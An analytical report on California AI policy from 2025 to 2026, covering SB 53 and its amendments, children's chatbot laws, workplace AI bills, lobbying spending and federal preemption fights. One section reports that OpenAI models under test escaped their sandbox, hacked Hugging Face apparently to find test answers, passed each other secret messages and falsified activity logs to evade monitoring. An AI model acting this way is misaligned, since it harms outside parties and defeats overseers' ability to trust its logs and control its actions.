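AI developers were divided over the bill. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final votes, arguing that without legal requirements, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programs. Google took no public position. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international rules as complying with the state's. The final law partly met this request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard that is at least as strict. After the signing, Meta called the law "a positive step", and OpenAI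 welcomed a path toward "harmonization with the federal government", as Tech Policy Press reported. Newsom said at the Clinton event, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry."

### The critics' case

The San Francisco Public Press made the most detailed case that the September amendments had gutted the bill. Its best example is the theft of model weights. In July the bill required developers to report a theft that could lead to safety risks, but after 5 September they had to report one only if somebody had been injured or killed. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats to civilization, called the theft of weights "a huge, huge red flag" because whoever has the weights can train away the model's safeguards.

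Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, agreed about that danger but defended the law. He called it "evidence-generating policy" and argued that because nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause, the state should first make companies reveal what they know. This is a good argument for disclosure in general, but a poor defense of the amendment, because the amendment makes companies reveal less. A state gathering evidence would want to know about a stolen model before anyone gets hurt.

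The newspaper also objected to the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which it calculated as $20,000 per life for an event with 50 victims. That comparison is unfair, because the penalty is for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework, not for the deaths. Victims could still sue over those under other laws. One September amendment made the bill stricter by lowering the number of victims in the definition of catastrophe from 100 to 50.

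The critics are partly right about whistleblowers. Earlier versions covered contractors, but the final law doesn't, so an outside tester who finds a dangerous flaw has no protection. The law also excludes most of a company's staff. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, another sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that the companies feared leaks of trade secrets and unfair public accusations, and that the sponsors took those fears seriously.

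But the newspaper was wrong to say that the law protects whistleblowers only after harm has occurred. A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's disclosure rules. Neither requires an injury. The newspaper seems to have mistaken the list of critical safety incidents, which helps define who is covered, for a list of what employees can report. Wiener, whom the newspaper portrayed as unfamiliar with the bill, correctly told it that protection applied before harm as well as after. Employees outside safety roles also keep the protection California law already gave anyone who reports a legal violation.

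### Since January 2026

The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and faced its first serious test that summer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their safety filters off when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own.

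OpenAI disclosed its part voluntarily. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and nobody suggested $1 billion of damage, so the hack was not one of the first three kinds of incident.

The fourth is less clear. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, though KQED wrote that the law excludes this kind of evaluation. Later in August, the research organization METR reported that the models had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception to get around monitoring. Whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk is a matter of judgment, and Snow had testified before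 METR published its findings.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible, because that bill covered events that raised the risk of critical harm, including autonomous behavior no user had requested. Wiener had told KQED earlier that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, was more doubtful and said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the hack.

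On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, credited DiFeliciantonio's Politico report of that day, so DiFeliciantonio was still writing for Politico that summer. Constantin described SB 53 as a law OpenAI "once fought". Politico reported when the bill was signed that the company did not publicly oppose it, so "fought" is too strong unless it refers to private lobbying.

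Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the law's first year for the Carnegie Endowment in *Trust but Verify*. They called the law a critical first step, but wrote that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they wanted a stronger system of outside evaluation. Their judgment is informed but not detached, since two of them, Singer and Cuéllar, helped write the report on which SB 53 is based, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. The first official figures on incidents and whistleblower reports are due on 1 January 2027, as are the Department of Technology's recommendations on whether to change the law's definitions.

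Some of what the legislature removed in 2025 has come back in a weaker form. SB 813, by Sen. Jerry McNerney, became law in 2026 and creates a category of state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations. Companies can choose whether to use them, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). If someone later sues over harm from a company's AI, a court can consider the audit, but the audit doesn't settle liability. The state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for approving auditors. A companion law, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, sets up a mandatory register of AI auditors from 2029, but it doesn't require developers to hire one either.

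Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 told agencies to recommend by 16 November whether to make independent verification mandatory, and to consider kill switches and broader incident reporting. SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, included audits and a shutdown requirement.

Wiener will not be in the state legislature to write the next version. He ran for Pelosi's seat in the autumn against Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. In September he and other lawmakers called on leading companies to slow AI development, but he did not ask for a complete pause. The Information reported that Chan conceded the day after the November election.

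## Chatbots, automated decisions, lobbying money and federal preemption

The preview issue of Politico's California Decoded, sent out on 7 March 2025, includes a first-person item in which DiFeliciantonio promotes a podcast (Politico, 2025). The items are not signed individually, so it is unclear whether DiFeliciantonio wrote any of the others.

The lead item was about deepfakes. Melania Trump was in Congress that week to promote the Take It Down Act, a bill to outlaw non-consensual deepfake pornography and make technology companies remove it when users report it. Two Sacramento Democrats, Sen. Aisha Wahab and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told the newsletter they welcomed her support. Wahab had written a similar state deepfake takedown law, and Bauer-Kahan had a bill against hosting and distributing deepfakes. Bauer-Kahan also said technology policy is "best done when consistent across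 the country". That is the usual argument for overriding state laws, though she later became a main author of California's. President Trump signed the federal act in May 2025.

Another item covered a bill by Sen. Tom Umberg on data from brain-computer interfaces, including implants like those from Elon Musk's Neuralink and headbands worn to improve sleep. The bill would let companies use the data only for the purpose they collected it for, so they couldn't sell it or train an AI model on it. Umberg presented the bill as protection from "the likes of Elon Musk". The newsletter went along with this framing but pointed out that Musk's device can't read thoughts.

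No known story on the chatbot, workplace or preemption fights that followed carries DiFeliciantonio's byline. Politico covered those fights closely, including in 2026 stories on OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's approach to Newsom and on Anthropic's strategy in the states, but neither has a confirmed DiFeliciantonio byline.

### Chatbots and children

A companion chatbot is an AI system built to hold ongoing, human-like conversations that meet a user's social needs. In 2025 the legislature passed two bills to protect children from these chatbots. On 13 October Newsom signed the milder one and vetoed the other.

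The one he signed, SB 243 by Sen. Steve Padilla, mostly sets procedures. Companies must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to crisis services. They must tell minors they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours, and take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages. An earlier version also restricted how companies could use a chatbot to keep people engaged, according to Axios' *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms* (2025). That restriction does not appear in the official summary of the law in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

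Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 instead set a standard for the product. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging suicide, violence or an eating disorder. Newsom said this could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using conversational AI, as Newsday reported. His concern was reasonable, because no developer can rule out every harmful reply from a language model, and a cautious company might have blocked minors altogether. But courts could have relied on the word "foreseeably" to excuse a company that had tested its product well.

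The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, instead blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Technology groups did prefer SB 243, according to LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025), a digest published a month before the veto. Newsom's choice therefore matched the industry's, but he would have made the same choice if he believed his own veto message. He said, "Our children's safety is not for sale," in that day's announcement from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025).

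Supporters of AB 1064 then filed a ballot measure, the California Kids AI Safety Act. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* described it as going further than the vetoed bill, with four risk levels for children's AI products, mandatory safety audits and a right for injured minors to sue. OpenAI filed a rival measure, then announced a joint one with Common Sense Media in January 2026.

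The legislature returned to the subject that year with Padilla's SB 1119, whose coauthors included Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. The Senate passed an early version 39 to 0. The bill requires companies to determine a user's age and give parents tools to limit what their children do with a chatbot. It reached Newsom's desk in August, and he signed it on 10 September 2026, according to *SB 1119* (2026), an entry in GovBuddy's bill tracker. The Associated Press was probably also referring to this law when it reported that month that chatbot operators would have to assess risks before releasing their products.

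Altman tried to speak with Newsom about the legislation the week before it passed, according to a Politico report relayed in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. The report suggests that OpenAI cared enough to send its chief executive. Newsom signed the bill, and the report gives no evidence that Altman changed anything.

### Automated decisions

An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes decisions about people, for example by scoring job applicants or prospective tenants. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018 would have covered such systems in hiring, housing, education, health care, lending, insurance and government benefits. The 2025 version would have required developers to test the systems for bias and given people the right to know about, correct and appeal the decisions.

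AB 1018 passed the Assembly and two Senate committees, but on 12 September 2025, in the last hours of the session, Bauer-Kahan put it off until 2026. LAist reported that she wanted time for talks with the governor's office and more than 70 opponents. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the delay partly to technology companies' concerns. Bauer-Kahan called the pause "not a retreat" in her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025). Both accounts can be true, since a bill's author who has the votes normally waits a year only if she expects a veto or wants to avoid a fight.

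The bill was much weaker when it came back. GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) reproduces the version of 28 August 2026. Under that version, a landlord who used a scoring program to screen tenants, for example, would have to give clear notice, which could be a general notice on a website. After rejecting an applicant, the landlord would have 30 days to explain the program's role in plain language and offer a way to find out which personal characteristics it measured, where the data came from and which factors weighed most. The applicant could appeal. The program's developer would have to supply instructions and technical information and keep records.

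The official digest of that version doesn't mention testing for bias, which had been the bill's main purpose. GovBuddy's summary still lists impact assessments, apparently because it describes an earlier text. The bill also excluded general-purpose generative AI unless somebody intended or advertised it for profiling people, so it might not have covered a landlord who pasted rental applications into an ordinary chatbot.

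On 30 August, the bill was waiting for a vote of the full Senate, with one day left in the session. GovBuddy's entry still showed it there on 1 September. The bill may have run out of time, or the tracker may not yet have recorded the last votes.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have regulated employers' use of AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and required them to notify the people affected. Newsom vetoed it on the same day as AB 1064. HR Dive quoted his complaint about "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He had made a similar objection to SB 1047, but it fits SB 7 better, because a business could have had to send notices about scheduling or productivity software that did little harm.

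McNerney returned in 2026 with SB 947, which covers only discipline and dismissal. California Employment Law Report's *2027's potential new employment laws are sitting on Governor Newsom's desk* (2026) described it as a narrower answer to the veto and gave the Assembly vote as 53 to 14. Newsom signed it on 30 September. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, set out its main rules:

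- An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss somebody.
- An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate the result, tell the worker afterwards and, on request, describe the worker's data that it used.
- An employer may not use such a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it.

The new laws ban employers from relying solely on AI to decide to fire someone. Employers can still rely on AI if a person checks the decision against other relevant information. The Associated Press left out "solely" when it described the ban in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). How much protection workers get will depend on whether that person actually reviews the decision or simply approves it.

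Newsom signed three other workplace bills that day. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), they limit technology that infers workers' emotions, generally ban surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and require employers to say in layoff notices when AI has replaced the jobs. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947 and the layoff bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

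CalMatters seems to have changed its summary of the result. The headline of Johnson (2026) is *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, but the article's web address and page title still have "only some" instead of "most".

### How money works in Sacramento

Companies can spend money on California politics in three main ways, and each has its own rules.

**Lobbying.** A company that pays people to influence legislation or state agencies must register and report its spending every quarter. The reports name the bills and agencies but don't divide the money among them, so they don't show what Meta spent on AB 1064. San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI* noted that state records also don't specify how much was spent on lobbying the governor.

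California limits how much a donor can give directly to a candidate. For legislative candidates, the limit is $5,900 per election in 2025 and 2026. A committee that campaigns without coordinating with the candidate can raise and spend unlimited amounts. In 2025 Meta set up such a committee for California elections and put $20 million into it.

**Ballot measures.** Anyone who collects enough signatures can put a proposal to voters. An ordinary law needs more than half a million in 2026. Contributions to these campaigns are unlimited. Sponsors can withdraw a measure until about four months before the election, so they can use it to bargain with the legislature. In 2018, the legislature passed California's main privacy law in exchange for its backers withdrawing a ballot measure.

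| Spender | Amount | Period | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies together | $39 million | 2025 | Influencing California politics, by CalMatters' count |
| Meta | $4.6 million | 2025 | Lobbying California officials |
| Anthropic | $200,000 | 2025 | Lobbying legislators and the governor |
| Meta | $20 million | 2025 | Its California campaign committee |
| Meta | $65 million | Reported February 2026 | Political committees that support pro-AI candidates |

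These figures shouldn't be added together. The $39 million total presumably includes some of the others, and the $65 million, which covers several states, probably includes the $20 million. Money in a campaign committee may also sit unspent for months.

Meta spent more on lobbying in Sacramento than it ever had before, and 23 times as much as Anthropic, which was in its first year of lobbying there. But Meta also has far more business before the legislature, including bills on social media, privacy and advertising. Neither figure shows how much the company spent on lobbying about AI.

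The lobbying figures can show which companies cared about California politics and roughly when they started to. They are poor evidence of influence, because companies spend most when a bill threatens them, and such bills often have a good chance of passing. Heavy spenders can still lose, and a company that spends little may get what it wants because the governor already agreed. A better test is to compare what companies asked for with what changed in the text, as the Assembly's privacy committee did when it recorded that SB 53's amendments addressed opponents' concerns. AB 1018 needs the same comparison, but the public record doesn't yet allow a very detailed one.

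Companies say they are defending innovation. Meta has argued that Sacramento's rules could hold back AI and cause California to lose its lead in technology. It has also said its committee would support candidates of either party who favor the industry. Unions, on the other side, also spend heavily on California elections, and in February 2026 their leaders told Newsom to regulate AI if he wanted to be president.

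The AI industry is also divided in national politics. In *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, Bond and McDaniel (2026) traced the heavy spending in that year's midterms to the industry's competing visions of the future. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wants stronger safeguards. Most of the tech money favored lighter regulation.

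### Attempts to override the states

Federal preemption would have made much of this spending in Sacramento unnecessary. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban covered both AI models and "automated decision systems", so it would have applied to SB 53 and the workplace bills. IVN's *California Lawmakers Push Back on Federal AI Regulation Ban* reported that the provision was two sentences long in a 1,116-page bill that passed the House by one vote on 22 May.

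Two days earlier, 35 Members of the California Legislature (2025), three of them Republicans, had written to House leaders, arguing that the ban endangered public safety and had nothing to do with the budget. The second argument also threatened the ban's passage, because the Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority only if its provisions have a real budgetary effect. Padilla, whose SB 243 was then moving through the legislature, told Axios he couldn't think of anything more "irresponsible or stupid" for Congress to do.

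Senators tied the ban to federal broadband money to get around the budget rule, then considered shortening the ban to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That count exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Sen. Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, also voted for removal after a compromise with Sen. Marsha Blackburn fell apart and the ban was clearly going to lose. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported the next day that state lawmakers expected another attempt.

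In November, Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, and a draft executive order leaked. Matsui (2025), a Democratic member of Congress from Sacramento, wrote a letter opposing both and warned that the order would use federal funding as a weapon against state laws. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, but Trump signed an order on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and agencies to look at withholding some funds from states that had them. It also called for a proposed federal law that would override state AI laws but leave those on child safety alone. That exception made SB 243 and SB 1119 look safer than SB 53.

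The order did not repeal any state law. The Constitution and federal law can override state law, but an executive order is neither. It can direct federal agencies and lawyers, who then have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. The privacy group EPIC has contested each of the administration's moves since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's claim about the president is well founded, but an agency's rules can override state law if Congress gave it that power, so the dispute over agencies is about whether Congress ever did so for AI.

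Efforts in Congress to override state AI laws continued in June 2026, when Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would do so for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft was a more serious proposal than the 2025 moratorium because a Democrat coauthored it, and its shorter period made it easier to accept.

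On 29 September, Trump announced that leading technology executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Newsom criticized him the next day for the lack of a comprehensive federal law and did not rule out a special session of the California legislature on AI.

Congress had not passed a general preemption law by early December 2026, so California's AI laws remained in force. Democrats' victories in the November midterms changed who would write a federal law, but may not have changed the odds of one passing. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard could follow.

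### One national rule or fifty

One argument for a national rule is the cost of compliance. A developer sells the same model in every state, and a small company can't easily follow fifty sets of definitions and deadlines. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, accepted that preemption would "in principle" make rules more consistent and compliance simpler (ARI, 2025). Another argument is that people in Ohio can't vote for California's legislature, but its rules affect the chatbots they use.

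Supporters of preemption often overstate the size of the patchwork. In May 2025 the commentators Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer put "1,000 AI bills" in the title of an article calling for preemption, but most bills never become law. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the moratorium, counted at least 200 laws that the moratorium would have blocked. These included bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving cars, which a company training a language model can mostly ignore.

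Defenders of state laws answer that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants strong federal minimum standards that states can exceed when new harms appear. States can also revise a rejected proposal quickly. Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025 and signed the narrower SB 947 less than a year later. But federal minimums don't give companies the single standard they want, since any state can still add to them.

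The effect of preempting state AI laws depends largely on what federal law replaces them with. The 2025 moratorium included no replacement rules, so a company freed from SB 53 would have had no equivalent federal duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident. California would find it harder to oppose a federal law that imposed those duties, and SB 53 already allows for a federal standard on incident reports.
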